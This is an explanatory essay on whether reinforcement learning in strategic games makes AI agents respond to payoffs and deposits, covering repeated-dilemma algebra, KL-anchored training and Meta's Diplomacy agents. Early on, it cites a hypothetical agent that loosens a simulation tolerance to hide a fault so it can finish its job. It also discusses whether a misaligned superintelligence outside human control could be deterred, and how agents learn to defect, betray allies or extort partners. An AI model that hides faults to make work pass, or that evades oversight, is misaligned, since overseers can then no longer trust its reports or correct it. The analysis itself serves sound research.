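# Whether reinforcement learning on strategic multi-agent tasks makes AI agents more payoff-responsive

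## What deterrence assumes about a player

Deterrence means discouraging an action by making it lead to a later loss. A supplier who cheats a customer loses that customer's future orders, and a tenant who damages a flat loses the deposit. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide, gives conditions under which such losses are large enough to keep a self-interested party honest. Designers of systems for AI agents (programs, now mostly built on large language models, that negotiate, trade or run software on someone's behalf) have begun to use those conditions. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of autonomous agents, uses one such condition, a deterrence inequality, to set the minimum stake participants must put at risk.

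An inequality of this kind restrains an agent only if the agent's behavior depends on what it stands to gain and lose. An agent is payoff-responsive if its choices shift in the profitable direction when the payoffs of its options change. It is deterrable if it forgoes a profitable deviation because later punishment would outweigh the gain. A language model learned most of its habits from human text, so neither property is guaranteed. Reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding it, might produce both, especially if the agent trains on bargaining, repeated dilemmas or the board game Diplomacy.

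Opinions differ on whether penalties can work on AI agents. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, points out that an agent can predict a consequence without bearing it. An agent told to rescue a failed physics simulation may foresee that loosening a numerical tolerance will hide a fault, and loosen it anyway because the deployment rewards finishing the job. Unlike a scientist who did the same, the agent has no career to risk, and a language model often keeps no memory from one call to the next unless developers add it. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases that many agents edit, therefore treats sanctions on memoryless agents as containment. Rate limits and suspended privileges reduce the damage whether or not the prospect of them changes an agent's behavior.

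By contrast, *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal proposal for making AI agents identifiable and liable, argues that penalties can work on an agent that feels neither fear nor pain, as long as it behaves in ways that tend to bring about particular outcomes. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a misaligned superintelligence that wants zinc and can either buy it or steal it. If humans can retake the zinc and punish the theft, and would lose less by doing so than by letting the theft pass, the superintelligence buys the zinc. But the model assumes that the superintelligence compares the two payoffs and takes the larger, so it gives no evidence that any particular agent is payoff-responsive.

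### The dilemma and the discount factor

The standard setting for the problem is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. The row player's payoff comes first in the table.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the usual names for the payoffs: the temptation T = 5 for defecting alone, the reward R = 3 for mutual cooperation, the punishment P = 1 for mutual defection and the sucker's payoff S = 0 for cooperating alone. A player gets more by defecting whatever the partner does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), but two defectors get only 1 each, while two cooperators get 3 each. Games with this conflict between individual and joint interest are called social dilemmas.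 *Payoff Control in Repeated Games* (Tan, Su and colleagues, 2021) adds the common requirement that 2R exceed T + S, so that players do better by cooperating every round than by taking turns exploiting each other.

A self-interested player has no reason to cooperate if the game is played only once. In a repeated game, the same players meet round after round and can respond to what others did in earlier rounds. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a player gives the next round's payoff relative to this round's. It can represent impatience or the probability that there will be a next round, and the algebra is the same either way. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 3 is worth 2.7 now if it comes in the next round and 2.43 if it comes in the round after that.

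Suppose the partner plays grim trigger: cooperate until the other player defects, then defect forever. Cooperating throughout earns 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which sums to R/(1 − δ). Defecting now earns 5 once and then 1 in every later round, since the best reply to a partner who will always defect is to defect as well. That sums to T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation pays at least as much when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ),

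and multiplying through by (1 − δ) and collecting terms gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a partner who punishes defection forever, a player who values the next round at least half as much as the current one does at least as well by cooperating. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham derive this threshold in their lecture slides, *Discounted Repeated Games*, and show that it rises to 7/9, about 0.78, when the temptation payoff rises from 5 to 10. Shorter punishments also require more patience. Northwestern University's course notes, *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, put the threshold at about 0.618 when the partner retaliates for two rounds and about 0.544 when the partner retaliates for three. The notes use slightly different payoffs, but their thresholds also apply to the slides' original game, because in both games the gain from one defection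 equals the loss from each round of punishment.

### Adding a deposit

Where the future weighs too little, a deposit can make up the difference. Let the player post, before the first move, a deposit whose loss would cost it B points in the round it defects. Defection now earns T − B + δP/(1 − δ), and the condition for cooperation becomes

B ≥ (T − R) − δ(R − P)/(1 − δ).

The term T − R is the one-round gain from cheating, 2 points here. The term subtracted from it is the value of the future cooperation that cheating destroys. At δ = 0.3, that cooperation is worth 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86 points, so the deposit must be at least about 1.14 points. A player who gives the future no weight (δ = 0) needs a deposit of the full 2 points, and at δ = 0.5 the deposit can be zero.

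All this assumes that every defection is detected. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (Qazi, 2026) gives a more general condition for networks whose service providers post collateral. To deter cheating, the lost collateral plus the discounted loss of standing must at least equal the gain from cheating divided by the added probability of failing an inspection. If an inspection catches half of all defections, and both the deposit and the partner's future cooperation depend on its result, the 2-point temptation counts as 4 and the required deposit at δ = 0.3 rises from 1.14 to 3.14. If cheating does not raise the chance of failing, no deposit is large enough. That case is realistic for AI work. According to *AgentCity*, an automatic check of digital fingerprints has a roughly zero chance of catching output in the correct format but with a subtly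 altered meaning, while a human reviewer has a 0.70 to 0.90 chance.

### What the algebra takes for granted

Both inequalities describe a player who registers the payoffs, looks ahead, expects the punishment and acts on the comparison. An AI agent can fall short on any of these.

An agent may not register the loss. If a forfeited deposit comes out of the owner's account and nothing in the agent's training or instructions connects that account to its choices, B is effectively zero for its behavior, however much money the owner loses. An agent whose horizon ends with the current task has an effective δ near zero for anything later. Whether an agent expects punishment depends partly on the punisher. Grim trigger is a believable threat because defecting against a permanent defector is also the partner's own best move. In Qazi's networks, program code seizes the collateral automatically, so the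 threat doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to punish. But an agent that has never met retaliation may not anticipate it even when it is certain. An agent may also work out the comparison correctly when asked, then choose on other grounds. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), a work on defense planning, sets out much the same conditions for deterring any target and expresses doubt that a powerful AI outside human control would meet them.

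Punishment can also change behavior without deterring anyone in this sense. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) translates fines into reward penalties for agents that are still learning, and into restrictions on tools and access for language-model agents. A reward penalty makes an action less likely after the agent has been penalized for it, whereas deterrence requires the prospect of the penalty to keep the agent from taking the action the first time.

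### Why selfishness is a different property

The payoff-maximizing player of game theory always picks the strategy with the highest expected discounted payoff. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, such a player may cooperate or defect, depending on what it expects of its partner, so the theory does not predict frequent defection. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by switching alone, and the repeated game has many. Two grim-trigger players are in equilibrium whenever δ is at least 0.5. Two players who always defect are in equilibrium at every δ, since neither gains by cooperating with a partner who will defect regardless. Results known as folk theorems show that, with patient enough players, almost any mixture of cooperation and defection that leaves each player better off than constant mutual defection can be an equilibrium.

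The prediction changes if the players know which round is last. In round 100 of 100, defecting can't reduce future payoffs, so both players defect. Round 99 then can't affect what happens in round 100, so both defect there too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round, so it predicts constant defection no matter how patient the players are. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this relies on strong assumptions, including that each player keeps believing the other will defect at the next opportunity even after a long run of cooperation, and people in long games of fixed length behave much as they do in open-ended ones until the last few rounds. An experiment still tests something different if the agent is told the number of rounds.

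Deposits can deter defection in the last round, when players have no future cooperation to lose. *Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme in which players pay into a fund after each round and a neutral intermediary refunds them at the end unless they deviated. The refund must be worth at least T − R, here 2 points, whatever the discount factor and however long the game. Two or three rounds are enough for most of the standard versions of the dilemma that the paper examines. Because nobody has paid anything before the first move, the scheme cannot sustain cooperation among players too impatient to cooperate in the open-ended game, though a sufficiently large deposit posted in advance can.

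Becoming more selfish and becoming more payoff-responsive are therefore different changes in an agent. A payoff-maximizing player with δ = 0.6 facing grim trigger cooperates when the temptation is 5 and defects when it is 10. An agent that always defects does the same thing in both cases. Its conduct is selfish, but no deposit or threat can deter it. An agent that always cooperates is just as unresponsive. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train language models on exactly the payoffs in the table, with a discount factor of 0.9, and the models ended up defecting. That outcome alone is equally consistent with a model that has become sensitive to payoffs and expects its partner to defect, and with a model that has learned to defect out of habit.

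### How training shapes an agent

Reinforcement learning changes the agent's policy. The policy is the rule, here a neural network, that turns what the agent observes into probabilities of its possible actions. As the agent plays many games and receives rewards, the training algorithm makes actions that led to better-than-average results more probable and the others less so. The discount factor is a setting that engineers choose for adding up rewards across rounds. The finished agent may not end up with a stable preference that matches it.

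This training procedure doesn't require the agent to use the payoffs. If the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0 in every training game, a policy that defects without comparing them earns the same reward as one that defects after comparing 5 with 3, so training doesn't favor the second policy.

The agent also needs partners. In self-play it trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, so it can practice without human opponents, but its partners change as it does. If the copies never retaliate, the agent has no chance to learn that cheating can lower its payoff. It learns that cooperating is futile if they always defect.

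Before language models play such games, developers train them to predict enormous quantities of text. Developers may then fine-tune them, which means training them further on a narrower task. When fine-tuning uses reinforcement learning, the model's messages and moves are its actions, and the game score is its reward. Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, and the weaker that penalty, the more the payoffs shape the model's behavior. A fine-tuned negotiator therefore combines habits from human text with habits that raised its score.

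### Four tests

Higher reward in the training game is the easiest result to show and the least informative about deterrence, because reward can rise when an agent learns the rules, stops making illegal moves or finds a weakness in one particular partner.

A more direct test changes only the payoffs. Against a grim-trigger partner at δ = 0.3, a deposit of 1 point is too small to make cooperation worthwhile, but 1.5 points is enough. A payoff-responsive agent should cooperate more often with the larger deposit and should not change its behavior when the experimenter rewords the instructions without changing the payoffs.

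It is harder to show that the threat of future punishment restrains an agent, because agents can also cooperate for a long time without any threat. Two grim-trigger players and two unconditional cooperators produce the same history. They differ only in their off-path behavior, meaning what they would do in situations that do not arise in normal play, such as after a defection. An experimenter therefore has to change the conditions of play, for example by replacing the partner with one that never retaliates and giving the agent enough rounds to find out. If the agent then defects where it used to cooperate, the prospect of punishment was probably restraining it, but if it keeps cooperating, something else was.

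The remaining test is whether the agent still responds to payoffs in games it did not train on. A cloud storage contract with a forfeitable bond has the incentives of a repeated dilemma, but it has no payoff table, numbered rounds, or action labeled "defect". An agent might respond precisely to the payoffs of its training game and still ignore the bond.

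## What theory predicts reinforcement learning will do

The argument that reinforcement learning makes agents payoff-responsive relies on an exact formula for the best policy a model can reach when developers penalize it for departing from its initial policy. The payoffs appear directly in that formula.

### The anchored optimum

The anchor policy, τ, is the policy that the penalty holds the agent close to. It may be a language model's behavior before game training, or a policy that imitates human players. Training looks for a policy π that maximizes

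average payoff − λ × KL(π, τ).

Here λ is the anchor strength, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log[π(a)/τ(a)] over actions a drawn from π. The divergence is zero when the two policies match and grows as π shifts toward actions that are rare under τ.

Write u(a) for the payoff of action a. Adding a little probability to that action changes the objective at the rate u(a) − λ(log[π(a)/τ(a)] + 1). At the best policy this rate is the same for every action, since otherwise moving probability from a low-rate action to a high-rate one would raise the total. Solving for π(a) gives

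π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(u(a)/λ),

where ∝ means "proportional to", with the probabilities scaled to sum to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) goes through the same derivation in full and concludes that training of this kind keeps the starting policy but tilts it toward reward.

In a choice between defecting (D) and cooperating (C), dividing one probability by the other removes the scaling:

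log[π(D)/π(C)] = log[τ(D)/τ(C)] + (u(D) − u(C))/λ.

The left side is the log-odds of defecting, which is zero when the agent defects half the time and negative when it defects less often. The first term on the right comes from the anchor and the second from the payoffs. Each one-point increase in the payoff from defecting adds 1/λ to the log-odds, whatever the anchor is, so 1/λ measures how payoff-responsive the agent is.

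Suppose the anchor defects 5% of the time, and defecting pays 1 point less than cooperating. With λ = 1, the trained agent defects about 2% of the time. If defecting instead pays 1 point more than cooperating, the rate rises to only 12.5%. With λ = 0.1, the same change in payoffs raises the defection rate from almost zero to 99.9%.

The cooperative anchor works like a bonus of λ log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94λ, for cooperating. Defection becomes the likelier choice only when it pays better by more than this, which is nearly 3 points at λ = 1 and about 0.3 at λ = 0.1. An action the anchor never takes keeps a probability of zero, however well it pays.

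The formula also gives the effect of a deposit. In this example, the agent faces a grim-trigger partner at δ = 0.3 and chooses once, at the start, between cooperating throughout and defecting throughout. The anchor again assigns a 5% probability to defecting.

| Deposit | Extra payoff from defecting | Defection at λ = 1 | Defection at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.14 | 14% | 99.98% |
| 1 point | +0.14 | 5.7% | 18% |
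| 1.5 points | −0.36 | 3.6% | 0.15% |

A payoff-maximizing player would defect in the first two rows and cooperate in the third. At λ = 0.1 the agent comes close to this, though its anchor keeps it cooperating 82% of the time when the deposit is slightly too small. At λ = 1, raising the deposit from too small to large enough lowers defection by only about 2 percentage points.

For an agent that decides afresh each round, *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the corresponding formula, which replaces an action's immediate payoff with its long-run value. Future punishment lowers that value, so it should also be able to deter an agent with a small λ, provided the agent's estimates of long-run value include the punishment.

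Real training only approximates this optimum. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues examined how developers code the KL penalty for language models in *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025). They found that the version popularized by GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, produces biased updates and so does not optimize the intended objective. Another variant has no effect on average, so the model trains roughly as if λ were zero. This matters because, as *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues, maximizing average reward alone pushes an agent toward a single outcome, and the penalty only opposes that push. The λ in a configuration file may therefore be a poor guide to how responsive the agent is. The scale of the payoffs also matters, since doubling all of them has the same effect as halving λ.

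### The same rule in economics

Economists have long used nearly the same formula to model people's choices. If the anchor gives the two actions equal probability, its term vanishes and the formula becomes the logit rule, under which options with higher payoffs are more likely to be chosen, but not certain to be. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) builds a theory of games on such rules. In a quantal response equilibrium, every player chooses noisily in this way and has correct beliefs about how likely the others are to choose each action. As the noise shrinks, play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

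Human behavior gives some reason to want a theory in which players respond to payoffs without always maximizing them. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) discusses the centipede game, in which two players take turns either taking the larger share of a growing pot or passing it on. Backward induction predicts that the first player takes at once, but in laboratory experiments fewer than 10% do. When the potential payoffs ran to thousands of dollars, people responded by taking more often, though still far less often than predicted. A trained agent could easily behave the same way.

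The anchor also has an economic counterpart. In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, Matějka and McKay model a person who must spend effort or money to learn what each option is worth. The person's best strategy is a logit rule with extra weight on options that looked good beforehand. The more effort or money learning takes, the more the choice depends on those prior beliefs and the less on the actual payoffs.

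Critics of quantal response objected that the theory can fit any behavior, even with strong restrictions on the random errors in how players perceive payoffs. Goeree and colleagues reply that this is true only of the theory's most general form, in which the errors for different options may be related or follow different distributions. Applied work normally assumes independent errors with the same distribution, which rules out many patterns of behavior. Fitting one model to several treatments at once rules out more.

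The objection also applies to trained agents. An agent that defects 12.5% of the time when defecting earns 1 point more could have an anchor of 5% and λ = 1, or it could defect 12.5% of the time whatever the payoffs. Measuring its defection rate under a second payoff setting can distinguish these explanations. If the rate is 2% when defecting earns 1 point less, the log-odds have changed by about 2 for a 2-point change in payoff, so λ is about 1. A third setting then tests the formula, which predicts about 51% defection when defecting earns 3 points more.

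### Computed payoffs and stored habits

The formula best fits an agent that evaluates payoffs when it decides. The Diplomacy agent in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) does this on each turn, weighing the estimated value of its moves against a penalty for departing from human play. For a network that acts without planning, u(a) is instead the payoff during training, and the policy stops changing when training stops.

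Suppose developers train an agent at λ = 0.1 on a game in which defecting always pays 1 point more, and it learns to defect 99.9% of the time. They then change the game so that defecting pays 1 point less. An agent that computes payoffs almost stops defecting, while one that has stored the winning move keeps defecting 99.9% of the time. Training a separate network on each payoff table would not show which kind of agent they are, because the two networks would behave differently, as the formula predicts, even if neither used the payoffs in front of it.

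Agents do learn such shortcuts. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The training levels already differed in layout, so thousands more variations that were irrelevant to the payoff would not have fixed this. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the result. By analogy, if defection always wins in training, rewording a dilemma's instructions a thousand ways does not teach an agent to compare payoffs.

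Turner argues more generally in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward strengthens whatever processes in the network led to it. A robot rewarded for putting trash in a bin gets better at spotting and lifting trash, but it need not acquire the aim of obtaining reward. Training selects for high reward and, just as strongly, for anything that always accompanies it. If the goal is the only red object in every training level, an agent that seeks red objects does as well as one that seeks the goal. Likewise, if defection always earned the most reward in a training dilemma, an agent that simply defects does as well as one that seeks reward.

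Turner's essay is about methods that adjust action probabilities directly, which include the usual algorithms for language models. According to the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the online commentator gwern disagreed with Turner and held that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

Deterrence doesn't require gwern to be right in this dispute. Turner thinks an agent is unlikely to reliably choose getting reward without completing its task over completing the task without reward. But to be deterrable, an agent only has to choose its moves according to the points or dollars they bring in the game, and it could do that without caring about the training signal.

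Varying the payoffs during training can favor an agent that compares them. If defecting earns 1 point more than cooperating in half the training games and 1 point less in the other half, a policy that ignores the payoffs averages the same as always cooperating. A policy that chooses the action with the higher payoff averages half a point more per game. Because a fixed habit no longer earns as much as comparing payoffs, training pushes toward the comparison. Turner similarly concedes that with a broad enough range of tasks, reasoning about reward may be reinforced by all of them, while a habit specific to one task is reinforced only there. The essay leaves open what happens when training starts from a pretrained language model, which may already be able to read a payoff table and compare the entries.

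It is less clear how much variation is enough. If only 2% of games reverse the payoffs, an agent that always defects loses 0.02 points per game on average, so training that stops slightly short of the optimum may leave the habit in place. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that this kind of failure is possible when training approximately maximizes average reward. In its experiments on small grid worlds, agents still learned the wrong goal under ordinary randomization of the training environments. Methods that concentrate on the environments where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score did better, though not perfectly. Langosco and colleagues similarly found that agents in mazes kept heading for the corner that had usually held the reward until the reward's location varied over quite a large area.

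### Why independent learners drift toward defection

Even an agent that computes payoffs needs to estimate what its partner will do, and it gets that estimate from training. In independent learning, developers train each agent on its own reward and treat the other agents as a fixed part of the environment. Each update improves the agent's replies to its partner's current policy without accounting for how those replies will change what the partner learns.

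Early in training, the partner's moves usually depend little on what the agent did before. Against such a partner, defecting earns 1 or 2 points more than cooperating each round and doesn't reduce later payoffs. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) notes that if players move at random, learning can settle only on always defecting. As both agents defect more, an agent that tries cooperating gets 0 instead of the 1 it would have earned by defecting. *Learned Collusion* (2023) describes how agents become trapped in defection because occasional experiments with cooperation, against a partner who mostly defects, confirm that defecting is best.

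Always defecting earns less against a partner who punishes defection. At δ = 0.8, it earns 5/(1 − 0.8) = 25 points against an unconditional cooperator and 5 + 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 9 points against a grim-trigger partner. Always cooperating earns 15 points against either. If a share p of partners play grim trigger and the rest cooperate unconditionally, always defecting averages 25 − 16p points, which is more than 15 when p is below 62.5%.

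The agent can't improve on these two policies by first finding out which kind of partner it has, because the partners behave identically until it defects, and after that a grim-trigger partner never cooperates again. The general threshold is (T − R)/[δ(T − P)]. Raising the discount factor δ lowers the threshold, but with these payoffs it never falls below half. An agent with any discount factor therefore learns to defect if most of its partners don't punish defection.

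A cooperative anchor protects cooperation only a little. With λ = 1 and an anchor that defects 5% of the time, defection becomes more likely than cooperation when fewer than about 44% of partners punish. If nobody punishes, the formula gives 99.9% defection. This fits the results of training initially cooperative language models against each other on their own rewards. The models learned to defect both in Piche and colleagues' work and in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025).

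The drift is a strong tendency, but it is not guaranteed. *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Usui and Ueda, 2021) checks all 16 deterministic strategies that depend only on the previous round to find those that two learners could both settle on. With payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, always defecting qualifies at every discount factor δ and grim trigger qualifies when δ exceeds 0.5, as in the Nash-equilibrium analysis. Win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates after rounds in which both players made the same move and defects otherwise, requires δ to exceed (T − R)/(R − P). That threshold is 1 with these payoffs, so the strategy never qualifies. Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, does not generally qualify either.

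Agents can learn win-stay, lose-shift when the payoffs are more favorable to it. Bertrand and colleagues studied Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a running estimate of each action's long-run value, and had the agent play a copy that shared its estimates. If the initial estimates are suitably optimistic, mutual defection yields less than the agent estimated, so it tries cooperating, and its copy does the same at the same time. Both then move in stages to win-stay, lose-shift. Two separately trained agents are not guaranteed to switch together.

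Developers can also change the training itself. In opponent shaping, an agent takes account of how its actions change what its partner learns. Piche and colleagues adapted one such method, Advantage Alignment, for language models. A simpler remedy is to vary the partners. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against fixed strategies with randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating after each outcome. Nobody told the agent which kind of partner it faced. These agents learned to cooperate with each other. Agents that trained only against another learner ended in mutual defection, as did agents that received information identifying their partner at the start.

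The fixed partners were not mostly punishers, so the 62.5% calculation doesn't explain the result. Weis and colleagues traced it to adaptation within a game. Faced with many unknown strategies, an agent learned to infer its partner's strategy from the first rounds and move toward a best response, the policy that earns the most against that strategy. The researchers then froze one such agent and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one by making cooperation its best reply while keeping a larger share of the payoff. When two extorting agents trained against each other, each pushed the other toward cooperating, which worked because each had become responsive to the other. The same responsiveness had let the new agent exploit the frozen one, so agents that threats can deter are also vulnerable to extortion.

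### What experiments should find

For agents that plan with payoffs, the log-odds of defecting should rise in proportion to the gain from defecting, and the rise should be steeper when the anchor is weaker. A Diplomacy agent with a weak anchor (small λ) should betray an ally more often as betrayal becomes more profitable, while one with a large λ should follow human habit even when that loses it points.

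For agents that train without planning, responsiveness to payoffs should depend largely on how much the payoffs vary during training. An agent that learns independently on a single payoff table should tend to defect, and may keep defecting even when a deposit is added that would deter a payoff-maximizing player. An agent trained on many payoff tables is more likely to switch to cooperating near the break-even deposit. But if it relies on the layout of those tables, it should fail to switch when the same incentives are described in ordinary prose.

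Changing the training partners should change what an agent learns, even if the payoffs stay the same. At δ = 0.8, a weakly anchored agent should learn to defect if half its training partners play grim trigger and to cooperate if three quarters do. That cooperation could be a response to the threat of punishment, or it could be a habit. Swapping in a partner that never retaliates would not show which, because an agent that never defects never finds out that its new partner won't punish it. An experimenter could instead force one defection and have the new partner overlook it. An agent that cooperated only because of the threat should then keep defecting, while a habitual cooperator should go back to cooperating.

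## How Diplomacy agents were trained, from self-play to CICERO

The best-documented use of anchored training is in the board game Diplomacy. In 2021 and 2022, researchers at Meta built a series of agents that estimate payoffs before every move, starting with one that learned only by playing itself and ending with CICERO, which negotiated with people in English. These agents are old by AI standards, but their planning is explicit and their designers published the anchor strengths, so a reader can calculate how much a given payoff changes their choices.

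### The rules

Each of the seven players commands a European power on a map of 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centers. A player with more centers can support more armies and fleets, and a player who controls 18 wins outright.

In the spring and fall of each game year, players first talk in private, two at a time. No rule makes them keep their promises. Everyone then writes orders for all their units, and the orders take effect simultaneously. A unit can hold, move to a neighboring region, carry an army across water or support another unit, including another player's. Equal forces block each other, so players often can't advance without a neighbor's support. A neighbor who promised support may withhold it or attack instead, and the victim finds out only when everyone reveals their orders.

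If nobody reaches 18 centers, most of the experiments below score players in proportion to the squares of their center counts. With final counts of 12, 10, 8 and 4, the leader scores 144/324, or 44%. Taking one more center from the runner-up on the last turn would raise that to 51%. Seven equally good players average one seventh each, or 14.3%, which is the benchmark for all the scores in this section.

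Most research before CICERO used a variant called no-press or gunboat Diplomacy, in which players cannot talk and can signal only through their orders.

### DORA: self-play alone

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, an agent trained without any human games. A player often has more than 10²⁰ legal combinations of orders, so one neural network proposes a short list for each player. A second network estimates every player's final score from the resulting board. The program searches for an approximate Nash equilibrium among the proposals, plays it, and trains both networks toward the result. It also alters the orders of neighboring units in good proposals, which finds strong moves that the first network missed.

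DORA was superhuman in a two-player version, France against Austria. Its average score over 26 games against top players was 87%, or 78% after correcting for luck. With two players, one side's gain is the other's loss, and an equilibrium strategy in a balanced game does not lose on average against any opponent. Self-play can therefore work without knowledge of how people play. DORA still fell well short of an equilibrium, since an agent trained only to beat it won about 90% of the time.

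The results were different in the seven-player game, where the researchers put one agent among six copies of another. The agents included SearchBot, an earlier agent that had learned from human games.

| One agent | Six opponents | Score of the one agent |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |

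Skill alone doesn't explain these results, because DORA didn't score above 14.3% among SearchBots and a lone SearchBot didn't do well among DORAs either. The results of the two DORA runs are even harder to explain by skill, because both runs used the same method from different random starting points, and each did badly when playing with the other.

Bakhtin and colleagues explain the results by multiple equilibria. If two allies want to attack a third player, they have to settle which of them moves and which supports, and the support works only if it matches the move exactly. Either arrangement is stable once both expect it, but a player used to one arrangement fails among players used to the other. Self-play settles on one set of such conventions, and nothing steers it toward the set people use. Starting the networks from human games helped a great deal. An agent trained this way scored 36.3%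 among six SearchBots, but 3.2% among six DORAs.

This matters for deterrence because retaliation may also depend on convention. An agent could choose the most profitable orders against copies of itself and still misjudge how people will respond to a betrayal. DORA estimated payoffs on every turn, but on the assumption that the other players would behave like DORA.

### piKL: planning with a human anchor

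A network trained to predict human moves has the opposite weakness. It follows human conventions but plays worse than the experts it imitates. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu et al., 2021) introduced piKL, an algorithm that combines the two approaches. Each player maximizes the anchored objective from the previous section, payoff minus λ times the divergence from τ, where τ is now a policy that imitates humans. Because each player's payoff depends on what the others do, the algorithm plans in repeated rounds. In each round, it applies the formula for the anchored optimum to every player, using each action's average payoff against the policies the others have used so far. Each player's policies, averaged over the rounds, settle into an equilibrium of the penalized game.

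In no-press Diplomacy, piKL predicted human moves as accurately as pure imitation and played substantially better. Jacob and colleagues also tested a related method in chess, where a setting similar to λ controls how closely the search follows the imitation network. The best setting for predicting the moves of players rated around 1900 gave the network less weight than the best setting for players rated around 1100. The differences in accuracy were small, but they fit the researchers' suggestion that stronger players are more sensitive to small differences in future value, which would make them more payoff-responsive.

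### Diplodocus: anchored self-play

Bakhtin and colleagues used piKL inside the training loop for their 2022 agent, Diplodocus. They kept most of DORA's method but replaced its equilibrium search with a version of piKL that draws each player's λ from a range, reasoning that some players follow habit closely and others calculate. The human anchor stayed fixed throughout training.

When Diplodocus plays, it models all players with λ values between 0.0001 and 0.1, but after the first turn it chooses its own orders with λ = 0.0001. If an action raises the expected score by a tenth of a percentage point, that gain multiplies the odds of choosing it by 1.01 at λ = 0.1 and by about 22,000 at λ = 0.0001. Diplodocus therefore comes close to maximizing its payoff, to the extent that its payoff estimates are right, while allowing for opponents who do not maximize theirs.

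Meta then held a 200-game no-press tournament with 62 human participants. Each game had six people and one of four agents, and each agent played 50 games. The people knew that an AI was playing but not which player it was. The two versions of Diplodocus, trained with different ranges of λ, averaged scores of 27% and 26%. They ranked first and third by Elo rating among the 43 human and AI participants who played at least five games. DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd. The standard errors were 3 to 4 percentage points, so the tournament does not prove that Diplodocus is better than the best humans, as the researchers acknowledge.

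The fourth agent, BRBot, had trained to maximize its own score, without an anchor, against players who followed the imitation policy. It averaged 23% in the tournament, too close to Diplodocus's results to show which agent was better. In games among AI agents, where the standard errors were about 1 point, BRBot scored 18% and the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%. According to the researchers, real players are less likely than the imitation policy to make very bad moves, so BRBot had learned to rely on blunders that rarely happened. An agent apparently scores higher if it assumes that other players also respond to payoffs. Such an agent also expects others to retaliate whenever retaliation benefits them, as deterrence requires.

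Diplodocus also departed from human habit in ways that experts came to admire. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the expert player Zijlstra recalls a game in which Diplodocus, as Italy, moved early into an Austrian home center, which players often take as an act of war. Diplodocus later fought its way back into its homeland and finished in an extremely strong position. Zijlstra now puts less priority on defending home centers under attack and pushes for safer territory such as Scandinavia or Iberia.

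The tournament's ending rule resembled a discount factor. At the start of each game year from 1909 to 1912, there was a 20% chance that the game would stop, so players who betrayed an ally could not be sure that the game would end before the ally retaliated.

### CICERO: adding language

CICERO, which Meta published in late 2022, played the full game of Diplomacy, including private talks between players. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues built it from separate parts and used reinforcement learning to train only some of them (*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*).

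**Writing messages.** The team started with a 2.7-billion-parameter language model trained on internet text, then trained it further to predict a human player's next message, using 12.9 million messages from 40,408 online games. The model's input includes the conversation so far, the board, recent orders and the player's skill rating. During play, CICERO always sets that rating to the top level so that the model imitates better players.

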